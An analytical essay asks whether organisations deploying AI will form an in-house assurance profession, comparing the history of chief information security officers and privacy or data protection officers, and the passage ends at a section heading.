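# Will organisations that deploy AI develop a dedicated assurance profession, and what would it look like?

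## What AI assurance is and how an occupation becomes a profession

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust for a stated use. This definition follows the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) and includes tests of a model's answers, impact assessments and formal audits. Most organisations that need this work rent a model from one of a few companies or buy a product that uses such a model, and someone on their staff then has to judge whether it is good enough for the job. Those people may come to form a profession, as accountants did, or they may do the work alongside another job.

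### A bank and its model

For example, Itaú, one of Brazil's largest banks, was introducing ia.i in October 2026, an assistant that customers talk to in ordinary language. About 300,000 customers had it in the first phase, and the bank hoped to reach all its customers by the end of the year, according to OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026). This is promotional material from a supplier and a poor guide to how well the assistant works, but it makes the arrangement clear. Itaú buys access to the model through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets the bank's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back.

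Under this kind of arrangement, a bank's staff write the standing instructions that go to the model with each question, decide which account records it may look up, and can keep a log of the conversations. Before launch, they can test the assistant on thousands of invented customer questions and count the wrong answers. But they usually cannot see the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its answers), the data it was trained on, or any test results that the developer keeps private.

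Suppose an assistant misquotes the fee for repaying a loan early in 12 of 1,000 test conversations. The staff can identify those 12 errors and add an instruction or a filter, or send loan questions to a human. They cannot look inside the model for the cause or repair it, and when the developer releases a new version, they have to rerun the whole test because the error rate may have changed. A deployer that downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own machines is better placed, though it usually still lacks the training data.

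Outside assurance firms have also told the UK government that poor access to information about AI systems gets in the way of their work. The firms they examine may withhold information to protect commercial confidentiality, because they put delivery first, or because they do not realise what risks their systems pose. Some may also fear that sharing too much will make the system less secure. A customer with only a standard contract probably gets less information than an assurer does from a firm that has agreed to be examined.

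Itaú also has a governance platform, IARA, which OpenAI credits with making the scale of the project possible. But someone still has to choose what the platform checks, read the results and have the standing to hold back a release. That person's mandate and authority matter a great deal. The mandate is what the job formally covers and whether it is assigned by a law, a regulator, the board or a contract. Authority is what the holder can do alone, such as stop a deployment or report directly to the board.

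### Who checks whom

Itaú is an AI deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, whether or not it built the system. OpenAI is the model developer, the company that trains the underlying model. "Upstream" means towards the suppliers and finally the developer. The supply chain can be long, since many deployers buy from a software company that rents the model.

In-house assurance is work by an organisation's own employees, such as bank staff who test the bank's AI assistant. It also includes checking the supplier. The same staff may send the developer a list of questions, or ask for test results before they renew the contract. This part of their job has the best chance of changing what the developer does. Outside assurance is work by a separate firm or body, such as an auditor, regardless of who hires it.

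Much of the literature sorts these activities into first-, second- and third-party, but "second-party" has two conflicting meanings. In the International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a second-party audit is carried out by a party with an interest in the audited organisation, such as a customer. The American National Standards Institute uses the term the same way in *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*. Writers on AI audits tend to use it differently. In *Going pro?*, an interview study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call an assurer second-party if it has a contract with the organisation it examines. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini made the same distinction earlier in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022).

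| Who checks whom | Quality-management usage | AI-auditing usage |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's staff check the bank's own assistant | First-party | First-party |
| A bank's staff check the model developer | Second-party | No clear place |
| A certification firm checks the developer, which pays it | Third-party | Second-party |
| A regulator checks the developer | Third-party | Third-party |

A certification firm paid by the developer is therefore a third party in one scheme and not in the other. This ambiguity has already caused a dispute. Pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, marketed a peer-reviewed study of its product as a third-party audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that many researchers objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues,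 2026) uses yet another definition, in which a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes employees of the same organisation who work on other teams. It is safer to state who is checking whom and who pays.

"Audit" and "assurance" overlap too. Groves and colleagues treat an audit as one kind of assurance and note that people often use the words interchangeably. Kim and colleagues borrow a sharper distinction from business accounting. By their definition, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for failures to comply. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. A company can buy an outside audit once a year, but assurance work that has to be done every time the model changes is easier to give to an employee.

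### Three theories of how professions form

A profession here means an occupation with full-time practitioners, its own training, an association, a code of conduct and some control over who may practise. The standard account of how occupations become professions is *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964) by the American sociologist Harold Wilensky, who studied the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events. People start doing the work full time, training schools open, practitioners found an association, the association campaigns for a licence, and a formal code of ethics comes last. Scholars have since applied this sequence to many kinds of work. *Can Professionalization Alleviate Job Burnout in Construction Workers in China?*, for example, applies it to migrant building labourers.

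Wilensky warned against using this as a checklist. In the same article he called licensing and certification loose criteria, less essential than autonomous expertise and an ideal of service, and he concluded that very few occupations would ever reach the authority of the established professions. Some readers seem to have missed this. In a short retrospective, *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), Wilensky recalled being astonished by how many leaders of professional associations had read the article and asked him to solve their status problem, which he declined to do.

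The retrospective also highlights an idea that Wilensky thought his most original and that readers had mostly overlooked. He argued that the best basis for a profession is knowledge that is neither so general that laymen already feel familiar with it nor so specific that it is "easily programmed". AI assurance has both problems. Advice to use AI responsibly sounds like common sense, while a software tool can run a bias test with a fixed formula, and more work is easily programmed now than in 1980. If there is defensible ground in between, it is presumably the judgement of what a given failure rate means in a given service and whether a supplier's evidence supports the buyer's intended use. People learn that judgement partly from supervised practice, and Wilensky thought this kind of knowledge persuades the public that a craft needs long training.

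From data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers, Wilensky also suggested that bureaucracy may weaken the ideal of service more than it threatens autonomy, and that attention to clients undermines the control that colleagues have over one another. In-house assurers would work for a large organisation that is both their employer and their only client. If Wilensky was right, the danger that managers will overrule their warnings is smaller than the danger that assurers will gradually stop thinking of the bank's customers as the people the job is for.

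The sociologist Andrew Abbott thought that earlier scholars had spent too much time on schools and associations and too little on the work itself. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) and *The System of Professions* (1988), he argued that professions compete for control of tasks, which he called jurisdiction, and that this competition decides their history. On this view, having a licence or an ethics code does little to show that an occupation is a profession. Abbott's examples, quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), are beauticians, who have licences, and estate agents, who have an ethics code. An occupation keeps its jurisdiction through abstract knowledge, meaning general principles that let it redefine a problem, claim it and keep others out.

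The contests can end in several ways. A later review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, mentions psychotherapists taking territory from the clergy, and lawyers and accountants finding a way to coexist. Librarians codified cataloguing, once an esoteric skill, and the work passed down to clerical staff. That last example is a reason to doubt that detailed standards will turn AI assurance into a profession. Standards make the work more consistent, but the more completely a standards body writes down the procedure, the weaker the case for having a specialist carry it out.

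In organisations that deploy AI, the likely contenders for assurance work are security teams, privacy offices, lawyers, internal auditors and risk managers. Each has some claim to judge whether a bought model is fit to use, and any of them could absorb the task. The work would then still get done, but no new profession would form. Abbott's theory can show where professions will compete but not which will win, because, as the reviewer complains, it has a great many variables and no formula for weighting them.

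Neither Wilensky nor Abbott explains very well why the thousandth company creates a post that the first ten created. The usual source for that is Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), which argues that organisations in the same field grow alike, even as each tries to change itself, through coercion, imitation and professional norms. Coercion comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy, and its plainest example is a legal duty to appoint someone. Imitation happens when managers who are unsure what to do copy a company that seems to know. Norms spread when people with the same training move between employers and bring the same idea of a well-run organisation with them.

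Each mechanism should produce different evidence. If coercion is the cause, organisations will create posts mainly where the law applies and around its deadlines. Imitation can spread a job title quickly without any law, perhaps after a well-publicised failure at a competitor, but companies that copy the title may not copy the budget or authority that goes with it. Norms depend on a body of trained people who share them, so they can sustain a profession but are unlikely to start one.

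### Four outcomes

"Will there be a profession?" is too blunt to forecast. It helps to split it into four outcomes of rising strength:

1. A named person at the deployer answers for AI assurance, possibly on top of another job.
2. The deployer has a separate function, with full-time staff who do this and nothing else.
3. The work is a recognised profession with a shared credential, one that employers in different industries ask for and that a person can take from job to job.
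4. The law requires deployers to fill the role and restricts it to qualified people.

A credential here is a certificate, registration or licence that shows a person's competence, and some count for more than others. According to the UK government, certification gives people the chance to build knowledge of a subject, whereas registration involves a regulated authority assessing their existing skills and experience against a professional standard. Accreditation is official recognition that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify others. Certificates could therefore be common in a market where nobody has the power to exclude bad practitioners.

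The outcomes need not arrive in order. A legislature can require every company to appoint someone to do assurance years before a respected credential exists. A stronger outcome also doesn't guarantee more influence over model developers. A supplier may worry more about a part-time appointee who can halt a launch than about a department of certified staff who can only advise.

### Choosing the cases

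Evidence about the future of an occupation has to come from older occupations. Information security, privacy and safety engineering are the natural comparisons, because in each of them organisations faced a technical risk that their managers could not judge without help, and employed someone to deal with it. Bank model validators and hospital clinical safety officers have narrower jobs but are closer comparisons, because they already check systems that their employers have bought from someone else.

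All five of these took hold, so studying only them would be misleading. Suppose that thirty occupations each set up an association and a certificate, and three of them became professions. Only one certificate in ten would have been followed by a profession, but someone who looked only at the three successes would find a certificate every time and might conclude that certificates create professions. These numbers are invented, but Wilensky's "very few" suggests that the real proportion is also low.

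So the comparison also needs occupations that failed to become professions, preferably ones that had some of the same advantages as those that succeeded. Bias auditors were backed by a law, software engineers had a licence, and chief digital officers had a wave of appointments across large companies, but none became an established profession. If a failed role had the same advantage that seems to explain another role's success, that advantage was not enough by itself.

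Even with three failures included, cases chosen by hand cannot give a success rate. Roles that disappeared early leave few records, so the list will make success look more common than it is. The cases are also not fully independent, because a company is likely to model a new office on one it already has. A forecast for AI assurance should therefore start with a low probability and raise it only for conditions that the successful occupations had and the failed ones lacked.

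## Chief information security officers: a job created by a bank theft

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the manager responsible for protecting an organisation's data and computer systems. Nobody held the title before 1995. Almost every company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, has hired a CISO in the past 20 years, according to *From Humble Beginnings* (Vasquez, 2024).

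### The Citicorp theft

In July 1994 several corporate customers of Citibank, part of Citicorp, noticed that $400,000 was missing from their accounts. Hackers led by a young programmer in St Petersburg had broken into the system that companies used to manage their cash, according to the FBI's *A Byte Out of History* (2014), which puts the theft at $10 million. SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, an interview with the man who became chief information security officer as a result, gives about $11 million in illegal transfers. The bank recovered all but $400,000.

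The loss was trivial for Citicorp, but its board worried that publicity would damage the bank's reputation. The bank had kept quiet about the theft, and the story came out only when the FBI sought the extradition of its main suspect, Vladimir Levin, from Britain. Just before the news broke, the board told the chief executive to find a security executive who could prevent another theft. He hired Steve Katz in 1995. A recruiter had told Katz that the job would carry the title of chief information security officer, which no company had used before, according to ISC2, an association that certifies security staff.

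Morgan Guaranty, a bank that is now part of JPMorganChase, had recruited Katz in 1984 to set up a security department, so Katz had done the job full time for a decade before anyone called it an executive post. This fits Wilensky's order of events, in which full-time work comes first. The theft brought the job rank and money, and Katz built a team of around 600 full-time and part-time staff around the world.

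Before that, in 1995, Katz visited Citicorp's 20 biggest customers, explained what had gone wrong and described what the bank was doing about it. None of them left. Although Citicorp was the supplier, Katz encouraged its customers to be more demanding, suggesting that they ask their other banks the same questions. Several later called to say that those banks refused to discuss their security.

It is less clear who Katz reported to. SecurityWeek says he was recruited by the business side of Citicorp, not by the chief information officer (CIO), the executive who runs an organisation's computer systems. But Katz also said that at an unnamed employer his boss was a CIO, who threatened to fire him for opposing a new system. Katz replied that this would have to wait until he had spoken to the board. SecurityWeek cautions that the story may be apocryphal. If it is true, Katz could make it embarrassing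 to overrule him but could not veto the system.

The theft made the need for a new job unusually clear, because the loss could be counted, there was a culprit, and customers noticed and complained. AI failures are often harder to see. If a bank's assistant misquotes a repayment fee to thousands of people, the total cost could easily exceed $400,000 without any one customer losing enough to complain. An organisation that waits for a failure as visible as Citicorp's before it appoints someone might wait a long time.

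### From a title to a legal duty

After the first appointment, the CISO took more than two decades to become a standard post, and most of the steps in that process did not mention the title.

| Year | Step | Must an organisation name a security chief? |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | ISC2 launches its CISSP certificate | No |
| 1995 | Citicorp appoints Katz | No |
| 2001 | US bank regulators issue security guidelines | No, but the board must oversee security |
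| 2002 | Congress passes the Federal Information Security Management Act | Yes, in federal agencies |
| 2003 | US health regulators issue a security rule for medical data | Yes, a "security official" |
| 2004 | Card companies publish a joint security standard | Yes, though the person need not be called a CISO |
| 2017 | New York's financial regulation takes effect | Yes, a CISO who reports to the board |
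| 2023 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopts disclosure rules | No, but listed companies must say who manages the risk |

The Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) credential is older than the CISO job. Katz obtained it in 1994, the year before he became a CISO. Candidates have to pass an exam, show several years of relevant work and accept a code of ethics. No law has ever reserved security work for people who hold the certificate, and it gained value because employers asked for it. A large push came in 2005, when the US Department of Defense, a very large employer, started to require approved certificates for security staff and contractors and put the CISSP on its list.

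The 2002 act was the first of these laws to create a dedicated post. It required each federal agency's CIO to designate a senior information security officer who had professional qualifications and whose main duty was security. This settled whether the officer must know the subject and have time for it, which employers often leave unclear. The act also placed the officer under the CIO.

In banking, by contrast, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required financial regulators to set standards for protecting customer data. The guidelines they issued in 2001 required a bank's board to approve a written security programme and receive a report on it at least once a year. A bank could comply without a CISO, but it needed someone to write the report. The guidelines also required banks to vet their service providers, put security duties in the contracts and monitor the providers where the risk justified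 it.

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies enforce the card standard by contract rather than by law, through the banks that process card payments. A shop that ignores it can face fines or lose the ability to take cards. The standard requires businesses to give responsibility for security to a CISO or another executive who knows the subject. DiMaggio and Powell would call this coercion too, and the standard reached many businesses that no financial regulator supervises.

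In July 2003, a California law began requiring companies to tell people when a breach had exposed their data, and other states copied it. Citicorp had kept its theft quiet for months, and these laws made that much harder for later companies. The laws did not require anyone to hire a CISO, but they led to more of the embarrassing incidents that make boards spend money.

New York's 2017 regulation went furthest. It covers banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services, except small ones. Each must designate a qualified CISO who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. The CISO may work for an outside provider, so even this rule does not guarantee an in-house post. The firm also decides who is qualified, and the rule requires no particular certificate.

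The SEC's 2023 rules apply to companies listed on US stock markets. As Vasquez explains, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Each year it must also describe which managers handle cybersecurity risk and their expertise. A company without a CISO can comply, but it has to tell its investors that it lacks one, and they can compare it with competitors that have one.

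Most large banks already had a CISO by the time New York made the post compulsory, 22 years after Citicorp created it, so the law probably did not drive the first wave of hiring. It did set minimum requirements for the post and extend it to organisations that would not otherwise have created one. Even so, most organisations with a head of IT still seem to give security to someone with a lesser title or another job. Vasquez cites rough estimates from a careers website of 7,523 CISOs in the United States and more than 69,240 CIOs, a ratio of about one to nine.

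Information security has reached the third of the four outcomes set out earlier, a credential that employers in many industries recognise. It has only partly reached the fourth, because some laws require a chief information security officer but none restricts the job to people with a licence.

### Whom the CISO answers to

Before 2000, security heads usually sat inside the IT department and held the rank of manager or director. In 2021, SecurityWeek still described reporting to the CIO as the most common arrangement. Katz thought this was the central mistake in how the job had developed. A CIO's job is to introduce new systems, and security checks delay them or make them less convenient. When the CISO and CIO disagree, the CISO is arguing with the person who can fire them. Katz would have renamed the post "chief information risk officer" and put it under the chief risk officer or the chief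 executive.

New York's rule does not dictate whom the CISO works for, but it lets even a CISO who reports to the CIO write to the board. This is useful, but it is only a right to be heard. None of the rules in the table lets a CISO stop a launch that the chief executive wants. AI deployers will also have to choose whom the people who test their AI systems report to. They will be tempted to put these testers under the executive whose bonus depends on introducing the systems, which would be a mistake.

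Research has not established whether having a CISO reduces breaches. Two studies address related questions, but neither isolates the effect of the CISO. Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013), in *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches*, found that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to report a breach. But Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, found that companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report one, particularly when the committee was new.

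Much better evidence would be hard to get from this kind of data. Citicorp appointed a CISO because it had been robbed, so a simple comparison of firms with and without CISOs would count the theft against the appointment. A competent security office also finds intrusions that a weak one would miss, which makes its employer look worse. Comparing New York companies just above and just below the size threshold for exemption might be a fairer test. For now, the spread of the post is poor evidence that it works. Boards had reasons to appoint a CISO whether or not the post worked, and the same will be true of AI assurance.

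### Two security chiefs in court

The two best-known legal cases against CISOs concern what they told outsiders about security. Neither established that a CISO is personally liable for failing to prevent a breach.

Joe Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, was investigating a 2014 breach at the company. He testified to the FTC about Uber's data security. In October 2016 hackers got in again by a similar route and took the names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that they also took the personal details of 57 million customers.

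Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the appeal court's opinion, describes how Uber instead paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report security flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research. Sullivan had helped to draft the agreement. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the hackers had downloaded unencrypted data. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive found out, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

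A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge imposed three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. Anderson's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* reports that prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge refused because the case was the first of its kind.

One of Sullivan's arguments on appeal was that the jury might have convicted him merely for staying silent when he had no personal duty to speak. The court answered that Uber had a duty to inform the FTC, and that any jury convinced he had withheld the information to obstruct the investigation would also have found that he caused Uber to break that duty. It upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*,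 2026), so the conviction stands.

The case against Tim Brown, the security chief of SolarWinds, had the opposite outcome. SolarWinds makes Orion, software that helps organisations manage their networks. In 2020 the company disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in Orion updates. The SEC sued the company and Brown in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) says this was the SEC's first formal action against a CISO.

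A judge threw out much of the case in 2024 but let a fraud claim proceed. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, and on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again. Brown kept his job throughout. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the dismissal to the agency's discretion and adds that it does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case, so it set no precedent that would protect other CISOs.

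Sullivan's conviction gives a CISO a good reason to refuse to hide a breach from a regulator. But American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that the SolarWinds case alarmed security leaders because routine internal assessments seemed to create personal liability. People who fear that a regulator will use their memos against them write vaguer memos. That would be a serious loss in AI assurance, where the main product is a frank written account of a system's failures.

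CISOs also tend to take on liability without matching authority. Since New York amended its regulation in 2023, the CISO has had to sign the firm's annual compliance statement alongside its highest-ranking executive. Refusing to sign may be the strongest leverage the rule gives a CISO, but it only works for someone who can afford to lose the job.

### What suppliers show their customers

A CISO's own staff can fix the organisation's passwords and servers, but the CISO usually cannot inspect a supplier's software and has to rely on what the supplier provides.

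The cheapest method is a security questionnaire, in which the customer asks the supplier about matters such as encryption, staff access and backups. One widely used form, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has 261 questions in its fourth version. The supplier answers for itself, often through a salesperson, and nobody checks the answers. They can still be useful, because a false answer may matter in a later dispute and a blank one is informative.

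A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report goes further. An accounting firm uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants to examine a supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a Type 1 report, the firm gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, often between three and twelve months.

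The supplier chooses and pays the accounting firm, and writes the description of the system being examined. It can leave out its own suppliers' controls as long as the report discloses this. Unlike most AI auditors, the accountants are bound by professional rules on independence and can lose their licences. But a customer who reads only the cover page may not notice that the examination didn't cover the product it buys.

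Even a careful reader of a SOC 2 report learns mainly about the supplier's organisation. Jonathan Villa of GuidePoint Security, a security services firm, argued in MSSP Alert's *New CSA Framework Aims to Close Gaps in SaaS Security* that SOC 2 and similar frameworks help a buyer decide whether a vendor is secure, but that the buyer also needs to know whether a particular application has the necessary security features. Villa's firm sells advice on this, but the point seems right. A SOC 2 report may show that the supplier reviews its employees' access every quarter, but not whether the customer can see who exported its data last night. The gap is wider with AI. A model developer's report can cover the computers that run the model but not how often the model is wrong, which is one reason some suppliers now pair it with an AI certificate.

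The SolarWinds attackers used the company's Orion software to get into at least nine US federal agencies, all of which had been legally required since 2002 to have a senior security officer. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, raised the alarm after investigating an intrusion into its own network. Ordinary supplier checks, such as questionnaires, were not designed to find malicious code in a signed update. The attack shows that a customer's security office can miss such code when the supplier's paperwork is in order.

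Purchasing has nonetheless changed what suppliers do, and CISOs deserve much of the credit. No general US law requires a software company to obtain a SOC 2 report, and companies pay for one largely because customers will not sign without it. Some of that pressure comes indirectly from law, since the 2001 guidelines and New York's regulation both make financial firms check their suppliers. A bank that asks for a report is partly protecting itself from its own regulator, and may care more about having the report than about what is in it.

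### The JPMorganChase letter

The CISO of the largest bank in the United States should be better placed than any other to get more than documents out of suppliers. On 26 April 2025 Patrick Opet, who held that job at JPMorganChase, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). It argued that software as a service (SaaS), which runs on the supplier's computers and reaches customers over the internet, was creating a weakness in the whole economy.

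Opet had two main objections. Customers now depend on a few large providers, so one breach can spread to all of them at once. Suppliers also connect their products directly to a customer's internal systems, which removes barriers that security teams spent decades building. Opet's example was an AI calendar assistant with permission to read company email. The assistant is convenient, but an attacker who breaks into the supplier can read the email too.

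Opet asked suppliers to give security at least as much priority as new products, to ship products with safe settings on by default, and to provide continuous evidence that their controls work instead of an annual compliance check. The last request amounts to a criticism of SOC 2. The letter contained no deadline, contract terms or threat to any named company. SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase's Patrick Opet's letter at RSAC hit a nerve*, an opinion column, called the letter one of the most talked-about moments of that year's RSA Conference, a large security industry event.

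The most concrete development afterwards was the SaaS Security Capability Framework, which the Cloud Security Alliance released on 23 September 2025. It defines 41 security controls that a product should offer its customers, in areas such as logging and identity management. The framework did not originate with Opet's letter, although MSSP Alert presented it as an attempt to address Opet's concerns. The Alliance's *SaaS Technical Controls Final Draft* had closed for public review on 3 April, 23 days before Opet published the letter. The letter may have brought the framework more attention.

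Adoption is voluntary. In April 2026, *Standardizing the SaaS Ecosystem* (de Haan, 2026) was still urging suppliers to build the controls into their products and customers to demand them, which suggests that neither was yet routine. There is little public sign that a major supplier redesigned a product because of the letter, though JPMorganChase may have won better terms in private negotiations.

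The bank's suppliers remained a problem. On 19 November 2026 JPMorganChase, Visa and Mastercard reported a cyberattack on their service providers, according to ABC News' *JPMorganChase, Mastercard, Visa report cyberattack on third-party service providers* (2026). JPMorganChase said the attackers had reached marketing data, which might include customers' names and email addresses. It did not name the suppliers or explain how the attackers got in, so the incident is weak evidence for or against the letter.

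Opet did mention one power that plainly works, which is cutting off suppliers that attackers have compromised. The bank had done this to some suppliers over the previous three years. It protects the bank quickly and needs nobody's consent, but it comes after the damage has started and does not oblige the supplier to build a better product. To get better products, Opet advised refusing risky connections until suppliers offer something safer. Refusing is hard when only a few companies sell what the business needs, as Opet complained in the letter, and organisations that rent AI models have at least as few suppliers to choose from.

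## Chief privacy officers and data protection officers: a job spread by law

Law did more to spread privacy officers than it did to spread CISOs, at least in Europe, where it led hundreds of thousands of organisations to appoint a privacy officer. The two main titles are chief privacy officer (CPO) and data protection officer (DPO). A CPO is a corporate executive whose powers the company decides. European Union law requires many organisations to appoint a DPO and protects that person's position.

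### The first privacy officers

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of how seven US companies handled personal information. Executives had left privacy to mid-level managers, who lacked expertise and dealt with problems as they came up. Smith blamed the ambiguity of US privacy law, as the Berkeley academics Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan recount in *Privacy in Europe* (2013).

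The CPO title is usually traced to 1999, when Ray Everett-Church took it at AllAdvantage, a company that paid people to look at advertisements while they browsed the web. AllAdvantage closed in 2001, but by then IBM and other large companies had appointed their own CPOs. No general law required them to, but they were worried about customers' trust and about what Congress might do if they ignored privacy.

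The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) dates its founding to 2000, a year after Everett-Church took the title, and it launched its first certificate in 2004. It had more than 12,000 members by 2013 and claimed 25,000 two years later. Privacy had an association and a credential while most companies still had nobody doing the work full time, earlier than Wilensky's sequence would suggest.

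The first broad legal duty in the United States to appoint a privacy officer came from health regulators. Their privacy rule, which most hospitals, clinics and health insurers had to follow from April 2003, requires each organisation to designate a "privacy official" who develops and implements its privacy policies. The rule does not require the official to have any qualification, independence or access to the board. Under official guidance, the office manager of a small medical practice may do the job alongside other work. The result is only a named person, the weakest of the four outcomes set out earlier.

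German law has required many companies to appoint a data protection officer since the late 1970s, and the EU later built on that model.

### What the GDPR gives a data protection officer

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies both to organisations that decide how to use personal data and to suppliers that process the data for them. Under Article 37, either kind must appoint a DPO in three cases:

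1. It is a public authority, other than a court acting as a court.
2. Its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale.
3. Its core activities consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data about criminal convictions.

The regulation doesn't define "large scale", but the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016), which European regulators wrote jointly, give examples. A hospital's patient records count as large scale, while a single doctor's do not. Several organisations may share an officer, who may be an outside contractor.

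Articles 37 to 39 then set out the officer's position and tasks. The officer advises the organisation, monitors its compliance and deals with the regulator. The officer's protections are unusually detailed for a corporate job, but each has a limit.

| Subject | What the GDPR requires | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice | No licence or named certificate |
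| Access | Direct reporting to the highest level of management | No set frequency |
| Independence | No instructions on how to carry out the tasks | The organisation still makes the decisions |
| Job security | No dismissal or penalty for doing the job | Dismissal on other grounds remains possible |
| Other duties | No conflict of interests | Part-time officers are lawful |
| Resources | Enough to do the work and maintain expertise | No minimum budget or number of staff |

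An employer may not tell the officer how to interpret the law, what an investigation should find or whether to consult the regulator. But the officer has no veto, so management can go ahead with a project the officer advises against. The Working Party recommends that the officer then be able to put the disagreement to top management, and that the organisation record why it rejected the advice. When the rejected advice concerns a data protection impact assessment, a written study of a risky project, the regulators expect a written justification.

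A written refusal gives the officer a modest power, because if the project later goes wrong, the regulator can ask for the file and whoever overruled the officer will have to explain why. The officer is also safer than a CISO in New York who has to sign the firm's compliance statement, because under the GDPR the organisation, not the DPO, is responsible for breaches. An organisation that neglects its duties towards the officer risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

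The GDPR's protection from dismissal is narrow, since it forbids dismissal of a DPO only when it is for doing the job. German law is stricter and requires an employer to have a serious reason for removing a DPO it is legally required to appoint. X-FAB, a company in Dresden, had a DPO who also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. The company removed him as DPO in December 2017 at the request of a state data protection authority, and again on the day the GDPR took effect. He sued to keep the post.

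The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) that a country may have the stricter rule, as long as the rule doesn't keep in place an officer who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest. The court said officers may have other duties, but there is a conflict if those duties lead them to decide why and how the organisation processes personal data, since they would then be checking their own decisions. It left the German courts to judge the facts, and the Federal Labour Court sided with the company that June.

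This test would transfer easily to AI. A deployer's AI assurer could do other work, but could not choose which model to buy or decide what to use it for. That would rule out many of the people a small organisation would naturally give the job to, such as its head of IT.

### Vague rules and powerful officers

Bamberger and Mulligan studied what companies do about privacy, as distinct from what the law requires. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed US chief privacy officers whom others in the field had identified as leaders. They then conducted similar interviews in Germany, France, Spain and the UK, and also spoke to regulators, lawyers and engineers. By the time their book came out in 2015, they had done more than 100 interviews, as they told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove.

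They found the strongest practice in the leading American and German companies, where the head of privacy was a senior figure with access to the board and staff inside the business units shared the work. One US company had 20 people who worked only on privacy and another 300 elsewhere in the business who handled it as part of their jobs. Companies in France and Spain concentrated on registering their data and reporting to the regulator. Heads of privacy in the UK came from lower levels of management. All four European countries were applying the same 1995 EU directive, so the directive alone cannot explain the difference.

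Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the officer's power to ambiguity. If a regulator specifies every form, the regulator holds the expertise and the company needs little more than a clerk. If the rules are vague and public expectations keep changing, executives depend on someone who can interpret them. One CPO's bosses asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and left the CPO to tell them what that meant. Their explanation fits Wilensky's warning about easily programmed knowledge.

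Ambiguity alone can't explain this, though, because Smith had blamed it for the neglect of privacy in 1994. Outside pressure then grew. The FTC took an interest in online privacy from 1995 and later punished practices it considered unfair or deceptive. Breach-disclosure laws like California's spread to 45 states, and journalists and campaigners gave privacy more attention. Vague rules probably strengthen an officer only when someone outside the company is likely to punish it for misreading them. In Germany, at least the duty to appoint an officer was clear.

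The sample also limits what the interviews can prove. Bamberger and Mulligan chose large, admired companies and did not intend the results to describe ordinary ones. Much of their evidence comes from heads of privacy, who have a reason to describe their work as important.

One of Bamberger and Mulligan's main examples has a similar weakness. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, who went to prison. Some years later the company fought in a secret court against the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data. They credit this change to the privacy and human rights staff, which Yahoo had strengthened in between, and point out that the law had not changed. But a congressional hearing had also publicly humiliated Yahoo's leaders, and that alone might have changed their minds.

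### The case that such offices produce paperwork

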